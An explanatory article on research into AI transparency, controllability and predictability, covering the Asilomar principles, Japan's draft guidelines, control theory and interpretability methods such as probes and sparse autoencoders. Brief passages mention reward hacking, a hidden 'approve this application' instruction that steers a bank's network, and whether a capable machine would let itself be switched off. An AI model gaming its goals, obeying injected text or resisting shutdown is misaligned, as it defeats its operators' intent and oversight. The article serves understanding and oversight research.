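# Research on AI transparency, controllability and predictability as a condition of safe deployment

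## What the Asilomar texts say about research, understanding and control

Research on AI transparency, controllability and predictability aims to let people understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems, steer them and forecast what they will do. Transparency is how well people can find out how a system works and why it did what it did. Controllability is how well they can make it behave as they choose, correct it and stop it. Predictability is how accurately they can forecast its behaviour, performance or safety before they use it. Some people think that governments and companies should pay for this research, and that developers should not deploy AI systems widely until the research has made enough progress.

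The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is the official text of 23 short statements that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. No principle asks for transparency, controllability and predictability as a set, and none makes research on them a condition of deployment, although people often trace that demand to this text. The words "controllability" and "predictability" do not appear in it. "Transparency" appears three times, once for openness among researchers, once for explaining failures and once for court decisions. The grouping of the three properties comes from reading several principles together, and partly from related texts, chiefly a 2009 report by a panel that also met at Asilomar and Japanese draft guidelines from July 2017.

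### How developers train a neural network

Understanding the demand requires knowing roughly how developers build current AI systems. In conventional software, a programmer writes every instruction, so if a payroll program underpays someone, another programmer can read the code and find the faulty line.

A neural network is a very large mathematical formula made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first outputs are nonsense.

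Training changes the weights. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the network guess the next word, and compares the guess with the word that really comes next. A formula called the loss turns the size of the mistake into a single number. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: whether a small increase in that weight would make the mistake bigger or smaller, and by how much. The computer moves every weight a short way in the direction that shrinks the mistake:

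new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developers pick. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network predicts text well. It has also learned grammar, facts and some ability to write programs, because these all help it predict text.

Nobody writes down how a neural network should do its task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's engineers design the rules of training, while the particular behaviours emerge as billions of weights are adjusted. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most seem to do several unrelated jobs at once. For example, a network can learn to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A programmer would write that rule in a line or two, but the network learns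 it from examples, and none of its weights is labelled with the rule. The developers can inspect every weight and still know almost nothing about why the model behaves as it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper on the same work, says of neural networks in general that "we still understand very little about how they work".

A developer cannot explain why an AI system did something by pointing to a line of code. Nobody can fully list what the system will do either, because nobody specified it. Tests help, but they cover only the situations the testers thought of.

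### Recombinant DNA in 1975, and an AI panel in 2009

Asilomar's symbolic importance comes from a meeting on recombinant DNA, genetic material that combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group around the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend research with recombinant DNA until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, and about 150 of them met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end it.

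In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended that most of the work go ahead under safeguards. They matched kinds of experiment to four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated facilities with air locks and compulsory showers. They wanted a few experiments deferred altogether, including the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They also listed open questions, such as whether the new molecules would help or hinder the survival of their bacterial hosts in nature. They thought it particularly important to answer these questions before anyone attempted large-scale applications, which made research a condition of large-scale use. This condition had some force because the US National Institutes of Health, which issued guidelines in July 1976, paid for the vast majority of such projects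 and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored the guidelines.

The first AI meeting at Asilomar had little in common with the biologists' meeting there in 1975 beyond the location. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), acknowledged the difference in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and a moratorium, whereas AI in 2009 showed "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and some of its practitioners found the pace disappointing.

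The panel doubted that computers would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and it suggested that scientists reassure the public on these points. The subgroup that considered these questions still wanted more research on how to understand and check everything a complex computer system might do, so that fewer outcomes would come as a surprise. A second subgroup, which dealt with nearer-term problems, asked for machine learning more transparent to people, including machines better able to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and for smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control.

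Together, those two passages set out most of the triad as a research programme, covering understanding, human control and fewer surprises, eight years before the text usually credited with it. Their writers thought catastrophe unlikely, so the case for this research does not depend on accepting the more alarming forecasts. The interim report gives no figure for funding and does not suggest that developers should hold back a product until the research produces results.

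### The 2017 conference and its 90% rule

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Horvitz and Selman sat on the scientific organising committee. The main conference drew people who ran or would later run the leading AI companies, among them Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. It followed a two-day workshop for researchers who held grants the Institute had awarded from 2015. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists workshop talks by grant holders on verification and on control, and a panel titled "Prediction". So the workshop included subjects from the triad, although the words "controllability" and "predictability" do not appear in the final text.

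The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers collected reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added new principles and wrote competing versions of several. The organisers then measured support for every version in a final survey and kept only the principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) wanted to apply this threshold to the development and use of the technology instead.

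A rule like that favours wording that hardly anyone objects to. The participants included heads of AI companies, academic critics and believers in near-term superintelligence, and a sentence such as "developers may not release a system until they understand it" would have needed the support of nine in ten of them. The rule's effect on the wording is an inference from the procedure, since nobody has shown that such a sentence was ever on the list, but it fits the final text, which is broad and defines few terms. Support could also be weaker than the threshold suggests. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with principle 19, on not assuming limits to future AI, but said in the same comment that it bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI and to distract from nearer problems such as job losses.

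The principles are not binding, and signing them was a declaration of support. Gizmodo reported that AI research was not subject to formal safety regulations or standards at the time. By June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed, according to the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a proposed resolution that would have expressed the state's support for the principles as "guiding values". The resolution was referred to a committee that August and never passed, and it would have created no duties for developers if it had.

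### What the 2017 principles require

Under principle 2, investments in AI "should be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". The principle lists four sample questions. The technical one is how to make future systems so robust that they "do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked". The others concern jobs and prosperity, the legal system, and the values and legal status that AI should have. Three of the four follow session headings from the conference programme almost word for word, which makes the list look more like a record of the meeting's topics than a research plan. None concerns how a system arrives at its outputs, so a funder could follow principle 2 without paying for any transparency research.

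Principle 2 calls for investment in AI to be "accompanied by" research funding, but it specifies no ratio, payer or date. A company that spent ten billion dollars on building models and one million on a programme in law and ethics would satisfy the wording. A condition of deployment would instead forbid release until the research had been carried out or, more strictly, had succeeded. A developer can satisfy principle 2 by spending, whatever the research finds, but under a condition tied to results, a failed research programme would keep the product off the market. The 2017 principles contain nothing like this stricter condition, but the Future of Life Institute has since endorsed one. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, calls for a ban on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work "will be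 done safely and controllably".

Principle 7, one of two provisions on transparency in the 2017 text, reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It applies only after harm has occurred. It leaves open who must be able to find out, how quickly and, most importantly, what counts as a "why". If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, for example, a log would show the scan it received and the verdict it gave, and an auditor might add that the training data held few scans of that type. Neither would identify the computation inside the network that produced the error, and the principle does not specify whether the log, the audit or an explanation of the full mechanism is enough. The answer determines how much research the principle calls for, because any competent engineer can keep a log, but explaining the mechanism in a large network is an open scientific problem.

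Principle 8 goes further but applies only to judicial decisions. An autonomous system involved in one should provide a satisfactory explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. The principle does not define "satisfactory", and a judge, a defendant and a computer scientist would probably each set a different standard. It also does not cover decisions about loans, medical treatment or military targets.

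The Asilomar texts mention control in several places, but never in the full sense. Principle 16, "Human Control", reads in part: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This concerns the initial choice to delegate, and does not address cases where a person freely hands a decision to a machine but later cannot correct the machine or take the decision back. The principle also does not specify whether the developer, the buyer or the people the decision affects should make that choice.

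Under Principle 10, the most demanding of the set, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that people can be assured that the systems' goals and behaviours align with human values "throughout their operation". Taken strictly, this rules out any highly autonomous system without such assurance, which comes close to a condition of deployment. The principle is weaker in practice because nobody defined "highly autonomous", settled whose values count when people disagree, or set a standard of assurance. A developer may point to a week of testing while a critic demands a mathematical proof. The word "designed" is also hard to apply to neural networks, because developers design the training and not the behaviour. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who helped to organise the conference, thought the principle too narrow. She wanted it to also cover systems that work closely with people,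 including those where a person makes the final decision.

Principle 6 is similarly qualified: AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Engineers may well be able to verify that a simple lift controller behaves safely in every state. Strong verification may not be feasible for a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, and then the requirement to verify no longer applies. The clause therefore requires less of developers when their systems are less well understood. A research-first rule would instead treat the impossibility of verification as a reason to delay deployment.

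The Asilomar principles mostly use "should". Three use "must", and two of those concern transparency, controllability or predictability. Under principle 22, systems "designed" to improve or copy themselves repeatedly, in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity, must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The text gives no examples of these measures. Because the principle covers only systems designed for this purpose, it arguably excludes a general-purpose model that was built for office work but turns out to be good at AI research.

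Under Principle 21, risks from AI, especially catastrophic ones, must be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 20 asks for "commensurate care and resources" in managing what could be a profound change in the history of life. The biologists of 1975 also wanted protection in proportion to risk, but they attached a scale to it. A researcher could look up an experiment's risk level and see what kind of laboratory to use. Nobody in 2017 supplied a similar scale for AI.

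These two principles also depend indirectly on predictability. Matching effort to expected impact requires an estimate of that impact, which takes some ability to forecast what AI systems will do. Principle 19 makes the estimate harder because it warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on future capabilities. Together, the three principles oblige a planner to spend in proportion to an impact that nobody can yet put an upper limit on. Depending on the forecast, a planner could use them to justify almost any budget for safety research, including a very small one.

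### Hibbard's refusal and Japan's draft guidelines

Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI safety and ethics, was an early critic of the transparency provisions. He had taken part in the Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. On 1 February 2017, he published his reasons for not signing the principles. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called the transparency provisions, principles 7 and 8, "much too narrow".

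Hibbard argued from the Institute's own text that if advanced AI could change life as deeply as principles 19 and 20 imply, many of its actions will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. A duty to explain harm is then of limited use, because people won't ask for an explanation of harm they haven't noticed. He worried mainly about manipulation by systems that talk with people all day, and with children as they learn to speak. Such systems could shift political opinions without any single incident that an investigator might examine. He thought the other principles offer little protection because they are ambiguous about whose values should prevail in a conflict, and without transparency the public has to trust "technology elites" to settle the ambiguities fairly. He proposed that developers publicly disclose the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems.

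He expected some to object that disclosure would teach malicious people to build dangerous AI. He answered that secrecy also protects misconduct by respectable firms, as when Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating in proprietary software, and that data are a bigger barrier to imitators than algorithms. He also expected the objection that firms and states would lose their competitive advantage, and answered that the stakes were too high for that to matter.

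The objection to principle 7 is sound, because the principle does depend on somebody noticing the harm. But developers cannot fully meet Hibbard's demand for openness, the proposed remedy, until transparency research succeeds. They can disclose what a system is for, what data it was trained on and how the training worked, but not how the finished network reaches its decisions if nobody knows. Publishing the weights would not change that.

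Japan's government was preparing a text that did use two of the three words, "transparency" and "controllability". Japan had proposed principles for AI development in April 2016, when it hosted a meeting of G7 ministers, and an expert body under its communications ministry, the Conference toward AI Network Society, then developed them for international discussion. The Conference's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, published on 28 July 2017, contained nine principles, including one on each.

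In the draft, transparency means that a system's inputs and outputs can be verified and its judgments explained. The principle applies to systems that might affect someone's life, body, freedom, privacy or property, and only "within a reasonable scope" given the technology. A footnote adds that developers are not asked to disclose algorithms, source code or learning data. Such disclosure was a good part of what Hibbard had wanted.

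Controllability is not really defined. Under the principle, developers should pay attention to "the controllability of AI systems", which is circular, and the substance is in the comment below it. First, developers should assess risks in advance through verification (checking a system's formal consistency) and validation (checking whether it does what people need in substance). One way is to experiment in a closed laboratory or sandbox before practical use. A footnote lists failures to look for, such as "reward hacking", where a system formally achieves its assigned goal but defeats the developer's intent. Second, developers should check whether supervision and countermeasures work, for example monitoring, shutdown, disconnection from networks and repair. The supervisor may be a human or another trustworthy AI system. This guidance is far more concrete than principle 16 of the Asilomar set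 and, unlike that principle, covers stopping and correcting a system.

The Japanese draft has no separate principle for predictability, although the concern appears throughout. The experts defined AI software by its capacity to change its own outputs or programs while in use, and they repeatedly reminded developers that a system may behave differently after it has learned something new. But the draft does not require research to come before deployment. The experts described it as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law" and wanted to avoid an excessive burden on developers. They encouraged testing before use but did not specify what result should stop a release. Governments were to help developers deal with the risks while also actively promoting AI research and development.

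### The 2026 principles on nuclear and biological security

In 2026 an Asilomar text on AI did set a real condition for deployment, but only in a narrow field. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar on 8 and 9 April to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological domains, and in June the conference secretariat published seven principles, separate from the 23 of 2017. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that AI must never initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that human decision-makers must keep the ability to review and override AI outputs even under severe time pressure. It also states that civilian and military authorities must be able to audit "both data and logic" in any AI system that supports nuclear decisions.

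The same principle ends with a condition on new systems for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and on new architectures for nuclear command, control and communications. States should deploy these "only when they are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". The burden of proof is on whoever wants to deploy them, and showing that they leave the risk unchanged is not enough.

It is unclear how anyone would meet the standard. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, so there are too few cases to observe a lower rate of use, and the evidence would have to come from exercises, simulations and argument. The principle does not specify who would judge that evidence. The demand for auditable logic is also hard to meet, because auditors do not yet know how to read the logic of a large neural network. The same document sets milder requirements for commercial developers.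 They should assess emerging capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase, but the principles specify no finding that would oblige a company to withhold a model.

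## How transparency, controllability and predictability differ

The 2026 nuclear principles call for logic that authorities can audit, human override, and evidence that a new system lowers the risk of nuclear use. A system could meet any one of these conditions and fail the others. Auditors might be able to read all of its logic while nobody could override it, or it might follow every command until it failed in a way nobody foresaw. Each property therefore needs separate evidence. A claim about any of them also has to specify whether it applies to one output, a whole system or a class of systems, and for whom the property holds, since developers, auditors, users and the public have different access and knowledge.

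### Transparency and disclosure

Transparency requires different information for different people. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused one loan. An auditor wants to know whether the network treats some groups of applicants worse than others, which requires information about the whole system. A researcher may want to know how networks of this type reach decisions, and an explanation that satisfies the researcher would probably be useless to the applicant. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, lists transparency for users and affected people, transparency for experts, and auditability as separate areas of risk.

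Disclosure means that a company passes on information it already has. It is easy to confuse with transparency because official definitions of transparency often describe disclosure. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), reproduces the definitions in their 2022 standard on AI terms. In that standard, a system is transparent if the relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about it, such as its features, limitations and data sources. The bank could meet that definition without knowing why its network had refused a particular loan. The standard has a separate term, explainability, for a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

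*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) quotes a more demanding definition from a transparency standard for autonomous systems proposed at the engineering association IEEE. Under this definition, the information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. The standard has the same limit as Hibbard's demand for openness, since a company cannot disclose causes it does not know. A developer could also understand a system and tell nobody, which would make it transparent to the developer but opaque to everyone else.

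### Predictability and reliability

Predictability concerns how well people can forecast what a system will do, while the ISO/IEC standard defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. Doyle and colleagues point out that a system can fail predictably, so it can be predictable without being reliable. For example, a translation program that turns every Finnish sentence into nonsense is unreliable for Finnish, but its users can predict the failure and avoid using it for that language.

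*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One performs worse on more winding roads, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. Another's failures follow no pattern that a simple formula can capture. A buyer who knew only the average would think the two equally good, but choosing the right roads makes only the first safe to use.

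Predictability also depends on who makes the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it relative to a set of prediction methods and the data, computing power and other resources available, because failures that look random to a passenger may follow a clear pattern for an engineer with records of a million trips. The forecast may concern a single request or the state of the whole field years ahead. It may concern the exact output or only a measure of how good or safe it is, which the paper calls a "validity indicator".

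### Controllability and obedience

Obedience to a single instruction is weak evidence of controllability, because it shows only that one request worked from one starting point.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), from Apple and two universities, tested a limited part of controllability, the ability to steer a model's output with prompts. They asked three small language models to write stories at a chosen level of formality, from 0 to 1. Another network scored each story, and the user's next message told the model how far off it was. With no sample stories in the first request, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns. With five samples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the opening conversations, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

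A model that can reach every level may still not deliver the one requested. Qwen3-4B typically came within 0.09 of the request, whereas Gemma3-4B could produce the same range but followed requests less closely. These were small models on a narrow task, and the guarantees do not transfer to other settings, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026. The experiment does show why one successful instruction is not enough to demonstrate controllability.

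Controllability also depends on who gives the instruction. If a loan applicant hides the sentence "approve this application" in a document and the bank's network complies, the bank has lost control of the network, even though the network followed an instruction. Stopping a system raises another problem, which is whether a capable machine would have any reason to let people switch it off. Researchers study this with a mathematical model called the off-switch game.

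### Four cases that separate the properties

Transparency does not guarantee predictability. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules are complete and leave nothing to chance, yet nobody could tell just from reading them that one pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Some patterns are easy to forecast, but no general method can determine for every starting pattern whether a given later pattern will ever appear. Usually people have to run the game to find out. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that a fully deterministic AI system is perfectly predictable in principle,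 but that finding the perfect predictor may be intractable.

A system can be predictable without being controllable or transparent. Astronomers can forecast a solar eclipse years ahead to within seconds, and they understand why it happens, but nobody can delay it. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing what caused them.

An amateur playing against a strong chess engine can be almost certain of losing, without knowing anything about the program, but cannot predict its moves. An amateur who could predict them would be as strong as the engine, because they could play the same moves. For safety, predicting the outcome is often enough. People can predict that a chess engine will win because its programmers built it to win and long experience shows that it does. They have no such basis for predicting the outcome with a capable AI system if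 they do not know what its training has led it to pursue.

A person can control a system that is not transparent to them. Someone who knows nothing about engines can drive a car almost anywhere, and can slow down or stop. Control does not require much predictability either. The driver must know that turning the wheel left turns the car left, but can control the car without knowing when a worn part will break. Even while the driver is in control, the car is unpredictable to a pedestrian who cannot tell where it will turn next.

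### Kalman's tests

Control theory, the mathematical and engineering study of how inputs steer a system, has exact definitions of controllability and of observability, a concept related to transparency. Both go back to Rudolf Kalman, who introduced the idea of a system's state into the field in the 1960s. The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment, such as a vehicle's position and velocity. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) defines a system as controllable if people can drive it from any initial state to any final state in finite time. A system is observable if people can work out its initial state from its outputs over time.

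For linear systems, in which effects simply add up, both properties have a test. A linear system that moves in steps follows two equations:

next state = A × state + B × input

output = C × state

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how inputs affect it, and C what the instruments measure. If the state has N numbers, the test for controllability places the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. These columns are the directions in which inputs can push the state, either immediately or through later changes in the system. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions among them. If the rank is N, inputs can bring the system to any state, and if it is lower, some states remain out of reach however long the sequence of inputs. The test for observability stacks the rows of C, CA and so on up to CAᴺ⁻¹ in one matrix, which must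 also have rank N.

A cart on a straight track is a simple example. Its state is [position, velocity], and A = [[1,1],[0,1]], written row by row. At each step, the position increases by the velocity, and the velocity stays the same unless an input changes it.

- With B = [0,1], the input is a push that changes the velocity. AB is [1,1], which points in a different direction from [0,1], so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. To move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 5, the operator pushes with +5 and then with −5. After the first step the cart is still at 0 but has velocity 5, and after the second it stands still at 5.
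- With B = [1,0], the input shifts the position and leaves the velocity alone. AB is [1,0] again, so the rank is 1. A cart that starts with velocity 3 keeps it forever, whatever the operator does.
- With C = [1,0], the instrument reads the position. CA is [1,1], the rank is 2 and the cart is observable. If nobody pushes it and two successive readings are 4 and 7, the velocity is 3.
- With C = [0,1], the instrument is a speedometer. CA is [0,1] again and the rank is 1. A cart at position 4 and a cart at position 400 give identical readings.

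Transposing the matrices, which swaps their rows and columns, turns the test for controllability into the test for observability, a relation that *When control meets large language models* (2026) calls duality. But a system can have either property without the other. A cart with a push input and only a speedometer is controllable but unobservable. Passing Kalman's controllability test proves only that suitable inputs exist. For every starting position, some sequence of pushes takes the cart to position 5, but an operator who does not know where the cart started cannot tell which sequence to use.

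Observability is also much narrower than transparency. It concerns the values of the state, and the test for it assumes that the engineer already knows how the system works, as described by A and C. The developers of a neural network can see its whole state, but that alone does not make the network transparent to them.

### Why the tests do not transfer to large networks

Large neural networks are nonlinear. Engineers can approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one, but the approximation holds only near a particular state. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) applies the rank tests to linear approximations of a type of network with internal memory, and warns that a system can pass them even when its states are poorly identified.

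Size is another obstacle because, according to Liu and Barabási, no algorithm for calculating the rank scales to large networks. The matrix also contains high powers of A, whose entries can become enormous or tiny, so small rounding errors can change the result. Structural controllability avoids the arithmetic by looking only at which parts of a network connect to which, but its standard theorems still assume linear behaviour.

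Language models add a difficulty of their own, because people steer them with text, which comes in separate units and does not vary smoothly. Cheng and colleagues found that existing methods for estimating what a system can reach either concern internal states instead of outputs, depend on assumptions that nobody can check for a closed model, or return ranges too wide to be useful. They replaced the rank test with sampling. The tester sorts the possible outputs into N categories, draws prompts at random from a chosen distribution and records which categories turn up. The number of samples must be at least N and at least

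log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

where p is the smallest probability that matters to the tester and δ is the accepted chance of missing a category at least that probable. With two categories, safe and unsafe, a p of 1% and a δ of 5%, the tester needs 368 samples. If none is unsafe, the tester can be 95% confident that unsafe outputs make up less than 1% of what such prompts produce. That could still mean thousands of unsafe outputs in a million conversations, and the guarantee does not extend to an attacker whose prompts come from a different distribution.

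A public chatbot that its users could fully control, in Kalman's sense, would be unsafe. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which applies control theory to prompts, calls a system controllable only if every state is reachable from every initial state. Users who could reach every output could obtain instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer wants to be able to steer the model widely while keeping some outputs out of users' reach.

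Parts of the theory are still useful for measurement. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) studies Mamba, a language model whose design draws on state equations like those above. The paper scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by how strongly it influences all later outputs. The score helps compare tokens but does not show that anyone can steer the model to a chosen behaviour.

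### The ISO/IEC definition

The ISO/IEC technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), written for working engineers, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller, either a person or another external agent, to intervene in an AI system's functioning. A system is controllable if it represents its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out instructions that change its state.

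These conditions roughly correspond to Kalman's observability and controllability but are much looser. TS 8200 requires only that a set of target states acceptable to the people concerned be reachable, rather than every state. The first condition is also partly circular, because whether the controller sees enough is judged by whether it can control the system.

Unlike Kalman's definitions, TS 8200 covers control transfer, in which one controller releases the switches or functions that steer a system and another takes them over. Designers should consider the time and energy a transfer takes and the uncertainty on both sides. If a self-driving car hands control to a passenger who has been reading, the passenger may need several seconds to understand the traffic, even if the steering wheel works perfectly. The rank test would not detect that problem, because it assumes that the right input can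 arrive at every moment.

TS 8200 calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. It distinguishes failure from lack of safety, so a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed but need not be in an unsafe state. TS 8200 recommends that designers identify a system's states during development, but notes that designers cannot determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Its method is therefore weakest for large neural networks, whose behaviour is hardest to list.

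### How the properties help and hinder one another

In practice, people usually need some of each property. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) claims that humans cannot control AI without transparency, which it defines as seeing a system's design logic, data sources and operational processes. As a general claim this is wrong, because a driver can control a car without knowing how it works. ISO/IEC take nearly the opposite view, that controllability can be important where the technology cannot provide full explainability. It is more convincing to claim only that a controller needs to see the state that matters, as a driver needs to see the road and the speedometer. Drivers can also do without understanding the car because mechanics and engineers understand it and can find out why the brakes feel soft. A large neural network has no equivalent of the mechanic as long as nobody can explain its internal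 computation.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls predictability a precondition of control, and warns that a human supervisor who cannot anticipate a system's failures may provide a false sense of security. Feedback reduces the need for prediction. The centrifugal governor on James Watt's steam engine kept the speed nearly constant by responding to changes after they occurred, so nobody had to predict the load. But feedback works only if the correction arrives before the damage is serious and pushes in the right direction. It can regulate a chatbot's tone, but an AI system that can delete a company's records in a second leaves no time for correction. Control can also make prediction easier, since an operator who can confine a self-driving car to straight roads in clear weather only has to predict its behaviour in those conditions.

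The properties can conflict when they hold for different people, as when a provider's control over a model makes it less transparent to the user. Many providers begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may not see. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models are generally observable without a system prompt and not observable with one. In some cases, the provider could steer the model through different internal states that produced the same text, so the user could not tell the states apart.

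Openness can reduce control as well. The ISO/IEC standard on AI terms notes that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can study its internal computation, but the developer can no longer correct or switch off their copies. Disclosure can also make forecasts less reliable. If the bank publishes exactly how its network weighs each factor, some applicants will change their applications to suit it, and the bank's estimate of how many borrowers will default may no longer hold.

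## Research on transparency: internal computation and written reasoning

Researchers want to find out why large neural networks behave as they do. Some work on interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation. Others study the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anyone can read a chain of thought, but it may omit what determined the answer. The internal computation includes everything that determined the answer, but it consists of billions of numbers that nobody has labelled.

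### Probes

While a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small program that tries to read one fact from that list. Suppose a company wants to know when users ask for help with a crime. Its engineers collect a few thousand requests, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. They then fit one weight for each number in the list, so that

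score = w · x + b

comes out positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. If x = [2, 1], w = [1, −1] and b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the probe flags the request.

Probes take little compute to train, but each covers a single concept, and somebody must first think of that concept and collect examples of it, so probes can't be trained for dangers nobody has imagined. Another weakness is that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

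### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like a full list of the concepts in a network, without guessing them one by one. They cannot get this list by examining single neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the patterns [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.6, 0.8], as long as few of the concepts are active at once.

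A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break each activation into a short list of such patterns, called features. It works in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Its training minimises this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Suppose an activation x is [4, 5] and the baseline b_d, roughly the average activation, is [1, 1]. Subtracting the baseline leaves [3, 4]. Multiplying this by the encoder matrix W_e, which has one row per feature, measures how well it matches each pattern. With the three patterns above as rows, the matches are 3, 4 and 5. The term b_e sets a threshold for each feature. If b_e is [−4, −5, 0], adding it gives −1, −1 and 5. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f = [0, 0, 5], and only the third feature is active, with strength 5.

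The decoder matrix W_d holds the patterns and rebuilds the activation from them. Five times the pattern [0.6, 0.8] is [3, 4], and adding the baseline [1, 1] gives x̂ = [4, 5], which matches the original activation exactly.

In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared difference between the original and the copy, in this case 0. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, 5, and λ is the penalty per unit of strength. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5. The first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, would also rebuild the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 0.7. Training therefore favours the description that uses one feature. Autoencoders trained this way also tend to underestimate how strong the features are, because the penalty rewards lower strengths. In this example, reducing the strength from 5 to 4.95 would lower the loss slightly, to 0.4975.

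The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers look up the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what those texts have in common, or have another model do it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in user requests. They trained ordinary probes on the raw activations and other probes on autoencoder features, then tested both on requests that differed from the training examples. The ordinary probes remained almost perfect. Probes limited to a few features did clearly worse, and adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave basic work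 on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The comparison gave the probes an advantage, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder could still be worth using when nobody knows what to look for, as with a hidden objective. But the result weakens the hope that features would be a better basis for every kind of monitoring.

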